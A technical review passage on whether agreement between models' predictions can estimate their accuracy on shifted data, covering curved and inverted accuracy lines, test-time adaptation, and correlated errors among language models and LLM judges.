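The theorem is weaker than Baek and colleagues' conclusion that a strong agreement line can't appear without a strong accuracy line. It bounds one part of a pair's distance from the agreement line, but the other two parts, which come from the scale of the shift and any change in covariance, could cancel that part. The theorem also concerns the worst pair in the pool, while R² depends on all of them.

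### Curved relations

Shifts that change how often different groups appear in the data can bend the relation. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six datasets. A majority group made up about 90% of the ID data and a minority group about 10%, while the OOD data contained equal shares of both.

Three of the datasets had a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the class in the training data but isn't part of what defines that class. In one, most of the cats were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors. A model can get most training pictures right by recognising whether the setting is indoors or outdoors, but it is then likely to mistake an outdoor cat for a dog.

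On these three datasets, the models' accuracies followed a tight curve. As accuracy on the majority rose, accuracy on the minority could fall at first, then rise after a turning point. These invented figures show how this bends the relation between ID and OOD accuracy:

| Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 76.0% | 60.0% |
| 90% | 35% | 84.5% | 62.5% |
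| 97% | 65% | 93.8% | 81.0% |

Between the first two models, ID accuracy rises by 8.5 points and OOD accuracy by only 2.5. Over the next 9.3 points of ID accuracy, OOD accuracy rises by 18.5 points.

To check that the shortcut was responsible, Liang and colleagues used 10,000 pictures of birds, planes, horses and cars. The models had to tell things that fly from things that stay on land, and the shortcut was whether the picture showed a vehicle or an animal. The researchers varied how closely the shortcut matched the correct answer, but kept the numbers of pictures in each class and of vehicles and animals the same. The relation became more curved as the shortcut became more reliable. On another dataset, models trained with three methods designed to cope with changes in the data also followed a curve.

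The probit transform straightened the relation on the three datasets with a rare group and no shortcut, but not on the datasets with a shortcut.

Agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly on datasets without a shortcut, but on datasets with a shortcut it followed a separate curve above the accuracy curve. An estimate based on agreement would be too high on those datasets. Liang and colleagues suggest that the models all learn the same shortcut and therefore make the same mistakes.

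An R² threshold may not detect this problem. If points are spread evenly along a curve whose slope doubles from one end to the other, a straight line still fits them with an R² of 0.99. It therefore also helps to look at a plot of the agreement points, which shows the bend without labels, though not the gap between the two curves.

### When better models do worse

In 2022, Teney and colleagues reported that ID and OOD performance are sometimes inversely correlated on real-world data. According to Sanyal and colleagues, Teney's group found that accuracy on the line holds for most but not all datasets and training settings. They also gave a simple linear example in which adding misleading features affects ID and OOD error differently.

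Sanyal and colleagues identified a combination of conditions that reverses the relation. In one experiment, they trained networks to classify handwritten digits as below five or not. They made some training labels wrong and coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. In the OOD data, the labels were correct and colour predicted them less well. The networks trained until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. With few wrong labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together, but with more, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

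The researchers found the same reversal when they fine-tuned more than 400 pretrained networks on satellite images. The training data linked certain regions with certain classes, and they added label noise with a probability of 0.5. ID and OOD accuracy were inversely related among the networks that fitted every noisy label. The relation was positive without label noise, and weaker but still positive for networks that trained on noisy labels without fitting all of them, for example because training stopped early.

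A linear example shows how memorising wrong labels can lower accuracy on shifted data so much. To fit a wrong label, a classifier has to use features unrelated to the class, though it may give each one only a small weight. Suppose an input has a score of 1, the classifier gives each irrelevant feature a weight of 0.1, and the shift lowers each of these features by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The score becomes negative about 6% of the time with ten irrelevant features and about 94% of the time with 40. The total shift in the score grows in proportion to the number of features, but its random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

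More training data may not improve OOD accuracy. In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, larger training sets improved ID accuracy with or without label noise, but lowered OOD accuracy when the labels were noisy. A larger set with the same share of wrong labels contains more of them for the model to memorise.

These experiments measure accuracy, so they don't show how agreement would change. If agreement on the new data still rose with ID agreement, ALine's estimates would favour the models that do worst on that data.

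### Are straight lines typical?

Lines are common on the usual benchmarks but may be less common under other shifts. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) attributes many of the lines to the choice of OOD data. It argues that researchers built the benchmarks to test whether models rely on spurious correlations, but that the OOD sets don't change those correlations in ways that would lower the accuracy of models that rely on them. Models with higher ID accuracy then also have higher OOD accuracy, even if they rely on these correlations. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* reports that benchmarks on which such correlations reverse do not have a strong positive relation between ID and OOD accuracy.

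Most of the evidence for ALine comes from shifts with straight lines. These include real shifts, such as satellite images from later years, and a user whose data change in a similar way can reasonably expect a line. But success on several benchmarks is little reassurance to a user whose models may have learned a shortcut that the new data reverse.

A straight line for a whole dataset can also hide failures within it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched OOD sets for groups of related inputs on which accuracy on the line does not hold, and found such groups in widely used benchmarks. Suppose one model is right on 80% of one half of the OOD data and 70% of the other, and a model with better ID accuracy is right on 90% and 66%. Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 78%, which may fit a line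 perfectly, while accuracy on the second half falls.

A search for exceptions will turn up some by chance, so a group is more convincing if its inputs share a recognisable feature and the pattern also appears in models that the search did not use. But ALine estimates average accuracy over all the new data, so a hospital could have an accurate estimate and still miss poor results on one kind of slide.

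## Can adapting the models to the new data restore the line?

Adapting the networks to the new data brings both accuracy and agreement back onto a line on several shifts where they were scattered. This method, called test-time adaptation, changes a trained network using only the unlabelled inputs it has to classify. Researchers developed it to raise accuracy, and its effect on the lines was unexpected.

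### Two ways to adapt

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers. For each channel (a feature computed at that depth), such a layer subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which keeps the inputs to later layers in a consistent range. After training, the network uses means and variances stored from the training data. If the new images are noisier or darker, these statistics no longer match the new data.

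BN_Adapt recomputes them. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested the method on altered ImageNet images:

1. Pass a batch of new inputs through the network as far as the first normalisation layer.
2. Compute each channel's mean and variance over the batch.
3. Normalise the channels with these values and pass the result on.
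4. Do the same at every later normalisation layer, then read off the predictions.

This adaptation doesn't change the model's weights. Statistics from a small batch are unreliable, so the user can blend them with the stored ones. For a batch of n inputs, the stored statistics make up N/(N + n) of the blend and the new ones n/(N + n), where the user chooses N. With N = 16 and a batch of eight, the stored statistics make up two thirds. A standard 50-layer network classified 39.2% of the altered images correctly without adaptation, 48.6% with batches of eight, and 50.7% when adapted on all the images with the same alteration.

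TENT, from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also trains a small part of the network. After normalising a channel, a layer multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. TENT adjusts only these scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. For each batch it takes these steps:

1. Normalise with the batch's own statistics and make the predictions.
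2. Compute the entropy of each prediction, −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the probability the network gives to class k.
3. Change the scales and shifts slightly, in the direction that lowers the average entropy.
4. Use the updated network for the next batch.

With two classes, probabilities of 60% and 40% have an entropy of 0.67, while 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33. TENT therefore makes the network more confident, which helps as long as its confident predictions are mostly right. On the most severely altered CIFAR-10 images, the error rate fell from 40.8% to 17.3% with recomputed statistics and to 14.3% with TENT. But for a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, TENT raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

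### Errors before and after

Kim and colleagues tested seven adaptation methods on nine shifts, with more than 40 architectures by the count in their introduction. They updated each network on one OOD batch at a time. After each update, the network classified one ID batch and one OOD batch. They then pooled the predictions to calculate accuracy and agreement.

On the tissue patches, TENT raised the R² for agreement from 0.15 to 0.97 and the R² for accuracy from 0.33 to 0.97. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, both values were below 0.4 before adaptation and close to 1 afterwards. ALine's error on the noisy images fell to 2.34 percentage points. The paper gives the error before adaptation as 10.76 points in one place and 11.99 in another.

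The next table gives average results for each group of shifts. The third column is the networks' true error rate, and the others are mean absolute errors of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points.

| OOD data | Adaptation | True error rate | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC | Naive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered CIFAR-10 | None | 31.4% | 6.02 | 5.87 | 8.31 | 5.45 |
| | BN_Adapt | 16.9% | 1.12 | 0.91 | 3.69 | 1.93 |
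| | TENT | 15.4% | 0.97 | 0.77 | 4.25 | 1.79 |
| Altered CIFAR-100 | None | 59.0% | 7.49 | 7.22 | 5.05 | 6.96 |
| | BN_Adapt | 42.7% | 1.43 | 1.13 | 2.89 | 2.33 |
| | TENT | 41.1% | 1.64 | 0.88 | 6.60 | 2.65 |
| Altered ImageNet | None | 80.4% | 6.00 | 5.95 | 3.95 | 9.06 |
| | BN_Adapt | 69.1% | 6.16 | 6.09 | 7.37 | 3.91 |
| | TENT | 56.6% | 4.62 | 4.57 | 5.98 | 7.48 |
| Tissue patches | None | 34.1% | 12.88 | 13.46 | 14.91 | 11.95 |
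| | TENT | 14.4% | 2.29 | 2.27 | 3.00 | 6.49 |
| Wildlife pictures | None | 50.3% | 3.53 | 2.82 | 7.12 | 3.00 |
| | TENT | 47.4% | 2.59 | 2.96 | 5.44 | 3.55 |

ALine improved most on the altered CIFAR images and the tissue patches. But on the tissue patches, ATC improved almost as much without using the agreement line, so the restored line can't be the whole reason for the better estimates there. Adaptation also made the networks much more accurate, which usually helps ATC.

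ALine's gains were small on altered ImageNet images. Recomputing the statistics left its error at about 6 points, while the error for difference of confidences fell from 13.7 points to 2.6. On the wildlife pictures, ALine-D did no better after adaptation than before.

### A complicated shift becomes a change of scale

In the two-class theory, accuracies lie exactly on a line when a shift changes only the size of the class means and spreads. Kim and colleagues checked whether adapted networks come close to this condition in the features that feed their final linear classifier.

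An invented example with a single channel shows how new statistics could have this effect. On the ID data, the channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and two equally common classes, A and B, have means of 1.2 and 2.8. On the OOD data, the channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, and the class means are 3.8 and 6.2. The classifier predicts class B when the normalised value is above zero. The accuracies are calculated on the assumption that the values within each class are normally distributed.

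| Data | Statistics used | Average for class A | Average for class B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | Stored | −0.8 | 0.8 | 91% |
| OOD | Stored | 1.8 | 4.2 | 60% |
| OOD | New | −0.4 | 0.4 | 67% |

With the stored statistics, both OOD class averages are on the same side of the cut-off. In a real network each channel moves by a different amount, and networks respond differently, so their accuracies scatter. The new statistics put the class averages back on opposite sides of zero, at half their former distance. The classes still overlap more than before, but the remaining change is in scale.

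The researchers measured this in real networks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Between CIFAR-10 and its version with Gaussian noise, the similarity of the class means averaged 0.69 without adaptation and 0.99 with BN_Adapt. The similarity of the covariances rose from 0.75 to 0.97.

The theory also predicts that the slope of the accuracy line equals the change in the size of the means divided by the change in spread. With BN_Adapt, the predicted slope was 0.751 and the fitted slope was 0.758. With TENT, they were 0.753 and 0.778. The largest difference was for networks adapted from different training checkpoints, with a predicted slope of 0.782 and a fitted slope of 0.838. This gap changes the OOD accuracy by less than two points for a network with 90% ID accuracy.

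This explains the accuracy line better than the agreement line. Kim and colleagues did not analyse what agreement requires, and a scale shift alone doesn't guarantee that agreement follows the accuracy line. A slope of about 0.75 is in the range where the simulated classifiers in the later linear theory had matching lines. In that theory, larger shifts make it harder for agreement to follow the accuracy line, which might be why ALine gained so little on altered ImageNet images, though no one has tested this explanation.

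### A tighter line without a smaller loss

After adaptation, the networks were still about 40 points less accurate on ImageNet images with shot noise than on the originals, but their accuracies lay close to a line. Adaptation therefore can't have produced this line simply by removing the accuracy loss, which would have put every network near the diagonal.

Conversely, an adaptation method might reduce the spread of the features without realigning the class means. Accuracy would then rise, but there would be no reason for the points to form a line.

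On shifts where the lines were already strong before adaptation, such as CIFAR-10.1, ImageNet-V2 and the satellite images, adaptation did not improve OOD accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The lines remained strong after adaptation, so on such shifts a user can estimate a network's accuracy with and without adaptation and keep the one with the higher estimate. *Reliable Test-Time Adaptation via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023), an earlier workshop version of the study, proposes using the estimates this way to tell when adaptation helps or hurts.

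The comparison is less reliable on the shifts where adaptation restores the line, because the estimate for the original network is still poor there. The estimate made after adaptation applies only to the adapted network. If a hospital adapted its tissue classifier, estimated an accuracy of 86% and then went back to the original, that figure could be about 20 points too high, judging by the average error rates in the table. The network also changes after each batch, so the estimate covers a series of slightly different networks and may not match the accuracy of the last one.

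### Choosing settings

Choosing the setting with the best ID accuracy usually gives close to the best OOD accuracy. But when Kim and colleagues tested TENT on altered ImageNet images, this choice fell 9.7 points short of the best setting when they varied the learning rate and 5.61 points short when they varied the batch size.

They compared the rule with other ways to choose without labels. ID accuracy was the safer rule, though it did not always do better. One alternative, IM, favours confident predictions spread over many classes. On altered ImageNet images, IM's choices averaged 1.05 points below the best, compared with 4.0 for ID accuracy. On the tissue patches, ID accuracy's choices averaged less than one point below the best, compared with 23.5 for IM.

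Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) reported less encouraging results in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*. They tested seven adaptation methods on five datasets, using batches of ten images and measuring ID accuracy after adaptation. Choosing settings by ID accuracy matched the best available settings in only 4 of 30 comparisons. For EATA, which combines entropy minimisation with filtering and a penalty against forgetting, the chosen settings gave 28.9% accuracy on altered ImageNet images, while the best gave 36.0%.

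ID accuracy did screen out networks that had collapsed to predicting the same few classes for nearly every input. Choosing by low entropy instead favoured collapsed networks, because they can be extremely confident. On altered CIFAR-100 images, it picked a TENT network with 5.3% accuracy when the best had 60.2%. Entropy is a poor check on methods such as TENT that already minimise it.

Adaptation can lower accuracy even with the best settings. On a dataset with several image styles, TENT's best settings gave 52.2% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for the unadapted network. With labels for 100 randomly chosen OOD images, Cygert and colleagues could usually find settings whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best.

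### Where the effect weakens

The results depend on what the adaptation changes. Using images with Gaussian noise, Kim and colleagues compared networks with different kinds of normalisation:

| Networks | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, unadapted | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| No normalisation layers | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Batch normalisation with BN_Adapt | 0.99 | 0.99 |

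Layer normalisation uses the values within a single input, so it has no stored statistics to replace. The researchers suggest that much of a shift appears in those statistics in batch-normalised networks, where it is easy to correct, but is spread across all the weights in other networks. SAR, an adaptation method they used for vision transformers with layer normalisation, strengthened the lines less consistently.

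If the table is right, agreement can look considerably more regular than accuracy in networks without batch normalisation. But the paper's introduction reverses the two values in the first row, so the columns may be swapped.

Changing only the classifier is not enough to restore the line either. *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* (Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021) introduces T3A, which uses the network's own predictions to build a typical feature vector for each class, then assigns each input to the class whose vector is nearest. With T3A, R² was 0.80 for accuracy and 0.46 for agreement. T3A leaves the features unchanged, so they probably remain misaligned.

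Most of the evidence comes from small and mid-sized image networks. Schneider and colleagues found that new statistics did not improve accuracy for networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and made the largest one slightly less accurate. It is unknown whether adaptation would tighten the lines for such networks.

### Estimates without a pool or ID data

ALine needs labelled ID data and several networks, but developers often adapt a single network because they no longer have the training data. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) instead uses disagreement within one network. It runs the network repeatedly with dropout, which switches off random parts of the intermediate layers, and counts how often the prediction differs from the one made without dropout. This rate is the estimated error, as in the earlier calibration argument.

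A collapsed network rarely disagrees with itself, so AETTA raises the estimated error when the predictions concentrate on a few classes. It divides the entropy of the average prediction by its maximum, then multiplies the disagreement by the inverse cube of that ratio. If disagreement is 10% and the ratio is 0.8, the estimated error is 10% × 0.8⁻³, or about 20%. A batch that really contains only a few classes would trigger the same correction.

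With TENT, AETTA's average estimation error was 4.0 points on altered CIFAR-10 images, 6.9 on CIFAR-100 and 6.1 on ImageNet. ALine's errors in the study by Kim and colleagues were lower, but the figures aren't directly comparable because AETTA estimates accuracy batch by batch. AETTA was much less accurate with some other adaptation methods. For example, its error with EATA on CIFAR-100 was 20.2 points.

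An alarm may be enough for a user who only needs to know when an adapted network has become too inaccurate. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) use the number of low-confidence predictions to calculate a lower limit on the average error so far. The alarm sounds when this limit exceeds the ID error by more than a chosen margin. The researchers reset the confidence threshold after every update, using 1,000 labelled ID examples, because TENT steadily makes networks more confident. When they made TENT collapse by setting a very high learning rate, the alarm sounded soon afterwards.

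The limit on false alarms holds only if the threshold doesn't flag too many correct predictions on the new data. This was true in nearly all the tests, but checking it requires labels for that data.

In *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tried to guarantee that an update improves on the original model. They prove that unlabelled inputs alone are not enough to determine this, just as they are not enough to determine a model's accuracy. Their method worked on simple problems with a few possible inputs, when they either made assumptions about how the labels had changed or checked the change using labelled data. On networks adapted with TENT, one error term alone averaged 45.9 percentage points, and the method rejected every update.

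Other recent work uses a few labels. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (Bang, Ahn and colleagues, November 2026) proposes requesting them for selected inputs during adaptation. The model must make its final prediction for an input before it can use the label, so each label helps only with later inputs.

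## Can the models agree and still be wrong together?

Models can agree and still be wrong together, and no calculation on their predictions can detect it. Suppose a hospital runs a pool of tissue classifiers on 10,000 unlabelled patches. Its pathologists count a certain borderline growth as tumour, but the hospitals that labelled the training data counted it as normal. The growth appears on 2,000 of the patches, and every classifier calls it normal. A classifier that would be 80% accurate under the training hospitals' definition is only 60% accurate under this hospital's. But the patches and predictions are the same under both definitions, so the agreement rates and ALine's estimate are too.

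Other changes to the labels would move the models' accuracies in different directions. If classifiers A and B are each right on 8,000 of 10,000 patches, and the correct class is changed to B's prediction on 1,000 patches where A was right and B was wrong, A's accuracy falls to 70% and B's rises to 90%, again with no change in how often they agree. A's accuracy could be anywhere from 0%, if the labels contradict all its predictions, to 100%, if they match them all.

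Garg and colleagues proved a general result that covers their example with two overlapping clouds. Complete knowledge of the labelled ID data and the OOD inputs determines an arbitrary classifier's OOD accuracy only if the user's assumptions about the shift leave a single possibility for how likely each class is at each OOD input. If two possibilities remain, a classifier that follows one of them where the two differ has a different accuracy under each. Estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier.

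Covariate shift is a common assumption that leaves only one possible value for the OOD accuracy. Under this assumption, the chance of each class at a given input stays the same, and every kind of OOD input also occurs in the ID data. The assumption fails if the definition of tumour changes. It also fails if a new scanner produces images that look like nothing in the ID data, because the ID labels can't then be used to infer the classes of those images.

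ALine only has to work for a particular pool of models, so it needs a different assumption, that the pool's accuracy changes in step with its agreement. The user doesn't have to know how likely each class is at each input. Whether the assumption holds depends on both the models and the shift, and it fails under the new definition of tumour.

### What the 2025 theorem covers

The theorem from the 2025 paper by Baek and colleagues concerns a narrower failure, in which accuracy leaves its line but agreement does not. Its meaning is clearer if we split a pair's distance from the line into parts, as the paper does. Write A(u₁, u₂, ρ) for the probit of the agreement between two linear classifiers with ID accuracies u₁ and u₂ (also as probits) and similarity score ρ. Let m be the slope of the accuracy line, δ₁ and δ₂ the distances of the two OOD accuracies above that line, and ρ′ the similarity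 score on the OOD data. Then the value on the line minus the actual OOD agreement is the sum of

scale part: m × A(u₁, u₂, ρ) − A(mu₁, mu₂, ρ),

accuracy part: A(mu₁, mu₂, ρ) − A(mu₁ + δ₁, mu₂ + δ₂, ρ),

covariance part: A(mu₁ + δ₁, mu₂ + δ₂, ρ) − A(mu₁ + δ₁, mu₂ + δ₂, ρ′).

The scale part is the error that comes from the two classifiers being too similar or too different. The accuracy part is zero when both accuracies are on the line, and the covariance part is zero when the shift doesn't change the similarity score. The theorem gives a lower bound only for the accuracy part, for the pair made up of the best classifier and the one farthest below the accuracy line.

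Suppose the best classifier has an ID probit of 2 (97.7%), the bad model has 0.5 (69.1%), and m is 0.8. The share of the bad model's deviation that must carry over to the accuracy part is

2Φ(0.8 × √(2² − 0.5²)) − 1 = 2Φ(1.55) − 1 ≈ 0.88.

The accuracy line predicts an OOD accuracy of 65.5% for the bad model. If its true OOD accuracy is 54.0%, it is 0.3 below the line on the probit scale. The accuracy part is then at least 0.26, and a direct calculation gives 0.27. The scale part is close to zero here, so if the covariance stays the same, the pair agrees on 55.7% of the OOD inputs, compared with the 65.7% the line predicts. This ten-point gap would be easy to see in the plot.

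With a larger shift, the accuracy and similarity parts can cancel. If m is 0.3 for the same two classifiers, the best classifier falls to 72.6% and the bad model should fall to 56.0%. If the bad model instead falls to 50%, which is chance, the accuracy part alone would put the pair 0.07 below the line. But the similarity between the classifiers, which the shift does not reduce, raises the pair by 0.09. They then agree on 56.7% of the OOD inputs, compared with 56.0% for a pair on the line, so their point looks normal. This can happen without a change in covariance, though such a change could have the same effect.

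The result also depends on the theory's assumptions that the classifiers are linear and the classes are normally distributed, and on the pool containing the best classifier. The last condition accounts for much of the result, because a model's agreement with a nearly perfect classifier is almost the same as its accuracy. A real pool may contain a network that is nearly perfect on the new data, but a user without labels can't confirm that.

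The theorem does not account for the new definition of tumour. If three classifiers had accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90% under the old definition, they have 60%, 65% and 70% under the new one. After the probit transform, these points still fit a line with an R² of 0.997. The theorem measures how far models deviate from the accuracy line, and none of these deviates much, even though the line itself has moved away from the agreement line.

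### Three ways the R² check can mislead

A user who relies on the R² of the agreement line can make three different errors.

| Error | Agreement points | Accuracy points | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Scattered | On a line | The user doubts a relation that does hold |
| Missed failure | On a line | Scattered | Estimates for individual models can be far too high or too low |
| Wrong line | On a line | On a different line | Estimates for the whole pool tend to err in the same direction |

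False alarms, such as those for CLIP probes on noisy images, do the least harm because the user only misses a chance to rank the models by ID accuracy.

The theorem makes missed failures less likely, but they occurred among the regression models of Lee and colleagues. The main 2022 study included too few shifts with scattered accuracy to show that missed failures are rare among neural networks.

A wrong line is the most dangerous error, because users are likely to trust it when R² is high. It can occur when the models in the pool are too similar, when the labels change, or for reasons no one has identified, as on CIFAR-10.2. R² measures how tightly the agreement points cluster around their own line, not where the accuracy line is, so a stricter R² threshold doesn't protect against this error.

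### Models that answer from a prompt

Nearly all the evidence for ALine comes from models trained on labelled ID data for the task. Many people now use a language model by describing the task in a prompt instead. Such a model may never have trained on the task, or its pretraining text may have included examples from both datasets. The labelled dataset is then no longer "in-distribution" in the original sense, but just the one for which the user has answers.

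*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* includes one small test of this case. It used OLMo checkpoints from different stages of pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model, which showed only weak relations between the two datasets in both F1 and agreement. Checkpoints of image classifiers had followed a line in the 2022 study, but those networks were learning the ID task throughout. The OLMo checkpoints were learning to predict text, and how well their performance carried over to the second dataset varied widely during pretraining.

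In this case the R² check would have worked, since weak agreement came with weak performance. But we can't infer how current models behave from one model from 2024. Later studies of prompted models mostly test a simpler idea, that an answer is likely to be right if several models, or several attempts by one model, agree on it. This naive agreement doesn't correct for mistakes that the models share.

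### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that pairs of models on the Helm leaderboard gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions mostly have ten options, pairs matched on 42% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 13% for random guesses. Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

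Sharing a developer explains only a little of this. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, and they gave the same answer on 99.87% of those, although the researchers knew of no announced link between the two models. A user who checked one model's answer against the other's would learn almost nothing from the second model.

These shared mistakes bias the common practice of using one language model to grade another. If the judge's own answer serves as the answer key, the model's measured accuracy is just its agreement with the judge, so

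measured accuracy − true accuracy = share of inputs with the same wrong answer − share on which only the model is right.

The next table shows this calculation for a judge with 85% accuracy, assuming the two give the same answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 95% |
| Both wrong | 12% | 4% |
| Same wrong answer | 7.2% | 2.4% |
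| Only the model right | 3% | 11% |
| Measured accuracy | 74.2% | 86.4% |

The judge makes the weaker model look better than it is and the stronger one look worse, which shrinks a real difference of 25 points to 12. The study found the same pattern on Helm. Judges there overestimated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underestimated more accurate ones.

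ALine could in principle use labelled ID data to correct for such a bias. These results show how large the correction would have to be, but not whether ALine's correction would be accurate on shifted data.

### Confident repetition of a wrong answer

Agreement between a model's answers to different versions of one question can be just as misleading. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from financial exams and company reports. They varied each question in up to ten ways, for example by reordering the options, translating the text or adding irrelevant sentences. They scored how consistent the answers to each question were, from 0 to 1, and called a question consistent if it scored at least 0.8.

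| | Items | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| All | 23,170 | 8.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones, but consistent answers were so common that they included 60% of all the errors. In 78% of those consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Raising the consistency threshold to 1 barely helped, and asking the question again would not help either.

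Asking the other model also helped less than it would have if the two models' errors were independent. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, among 4,264 items both models answered, independent errors would coincide on about 45. They found 159 items on which both models were consistently wrong, which they report as 3.5 times the expected number. They also report 282 shared errors in total. If the 45 includes errors of any kind, as their description suggests, 282 is the fairer comparison and the ratio is above six.

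Neither ratio necessarily means that the models reason alike, because even unrelated models will both fail more often on harder questions. The items also appear to be versions of no more than 800 questions, so a single misleading question can count several times. Whatever the cause of the shared errors, they will still mislead a user who takes agreement as a sign of correctness.

Models can also share an interpretation that people reject. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a test in which three language models classified why students had made mistakes in mathematics tutoring conversations. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was between 0.76 and 0.78 for pairs of models, but only between 0.52 and 0.60 for a model and the agreed human labels. The test had only 100 items, and the reason for a student's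 mistake is partly a matter of judgement. But if the user wants to predict the human labels, agreement among the models overstated how well they did so.

### Does mixing model families help?

Gorbett and colleagues tested the usual advice to pair models from different developers. They studied false agreement, in which two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and r is the correlation between these errors, then

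false agreement = e₁e₂ + r × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)).

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, the average the researchers found within families for one kind of probe, both would accept 9.8%. At 0.26, the average across families, both would accept 8.2%. Cutting each model's error rate to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower this to 6.8%, so using a more accurate model can reduce false agreement more than using one from a different family.

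Mixing families helped even less than this example suggests. For one kind of probe, false agreement fell from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, but for another kind it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the two models come from different families.

The researchers also found a way to prove some shared errors without labels. They gave each model two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, both have accepted the false one. How often this happens is a lower limit on how often the models agree on a wrong answer. This is consistent with the result of Garg and colleagues, because the logical relation between the claims is knowledge about the correct labels.

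But the limit misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent. After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in their written answers. At worst, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. A low contradiction rate therefore doesn't show that shared errors are rare, and it could even come from models that are wrong in a more self-consistent way.

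Shared errors can be partly detected from the models' internal activity. A detector trained on labelled examples of this activity had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar data, meaning it had an 82% chance of ranking a randomly chosen false agreement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Chance performance is 0.5. On datasets it had not trained on, where a user would want the detector, its AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66.

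### Cases where agreement did track accuracy

Other studies from 2026 found agreement more useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports tests on programming problems, where two programs count as agreeing if they produce the same outputs on a shared set of inputs. When all the models on a panel agreed, their programs passed the hidden tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the panel split. Programs can fail in many ways, so two wrong programs are less likely to match than two wrong answers to a four-option multiple-choice question.

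The study also measured the average correlation between errors, which was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 for models of different families. On a set of competition mathematics problems, taking the most common of 32 answers from one model gave 43.3% accuracy, while using one answer from each of four models gave 70.0%. Some of that gain may come from the other models' ability rather than their independence, but drawing more answers from the first model had stopped helping after about eight.

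Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 attempts per question in each run. Agreement among the attempts was always positively related to correctness, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. It was most useful for mid-tier models that still had room to improve and least useful for the most consistent frontier model, which was overconfident without being more accurate.

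Agreement between models can indicate accuracy when a model's agreement with itself does not. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) showed eye charts to four commercial models, each in a fast and a slower reasoning mode. The models had to report whether each letter E pointed left, right, up or down. In fast mode, Gemini gave a single answer for the whole chart in 96% of the trials in which every letter pointed the same way, yet its overall accuracy was only 43.0%.

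The researchers then used the most common answer across all models, modes and operators in place of the correct one. Across the eight combinations of model and mode, agreement with this consensus had a correlation of 0.998 with accuracy. For Gemini in fast mode, the consensus put estimated accuracy at 44.2%, and the true figure was 43.0%. The method worked because the models made different mistakes, so a wrong answer could not easily get more votes than the correct one. Claude tended to misread upward letters as pointing down, while most of Gemini's errors were towards the right. If most of the models had shared one bias, the consensus would have been wrong, and the most accurate model could have had the lowest score.

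A line fitted to consistency can also predict accuracy. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, asked 12 language models two-step questions, such as who was First Lady when the Second World War ended. Each model answered once directly and once step by step, and its consistency was how well the two answers matched. Across the 12 models, consistency correlated with accuracy at 0.86 to 0.94 on all four datasets. Ordinary self-consistency, the agreement among ten sampled answers, did about as well on two datasets but correlated at only 0.43 and 0.46 on the other two.

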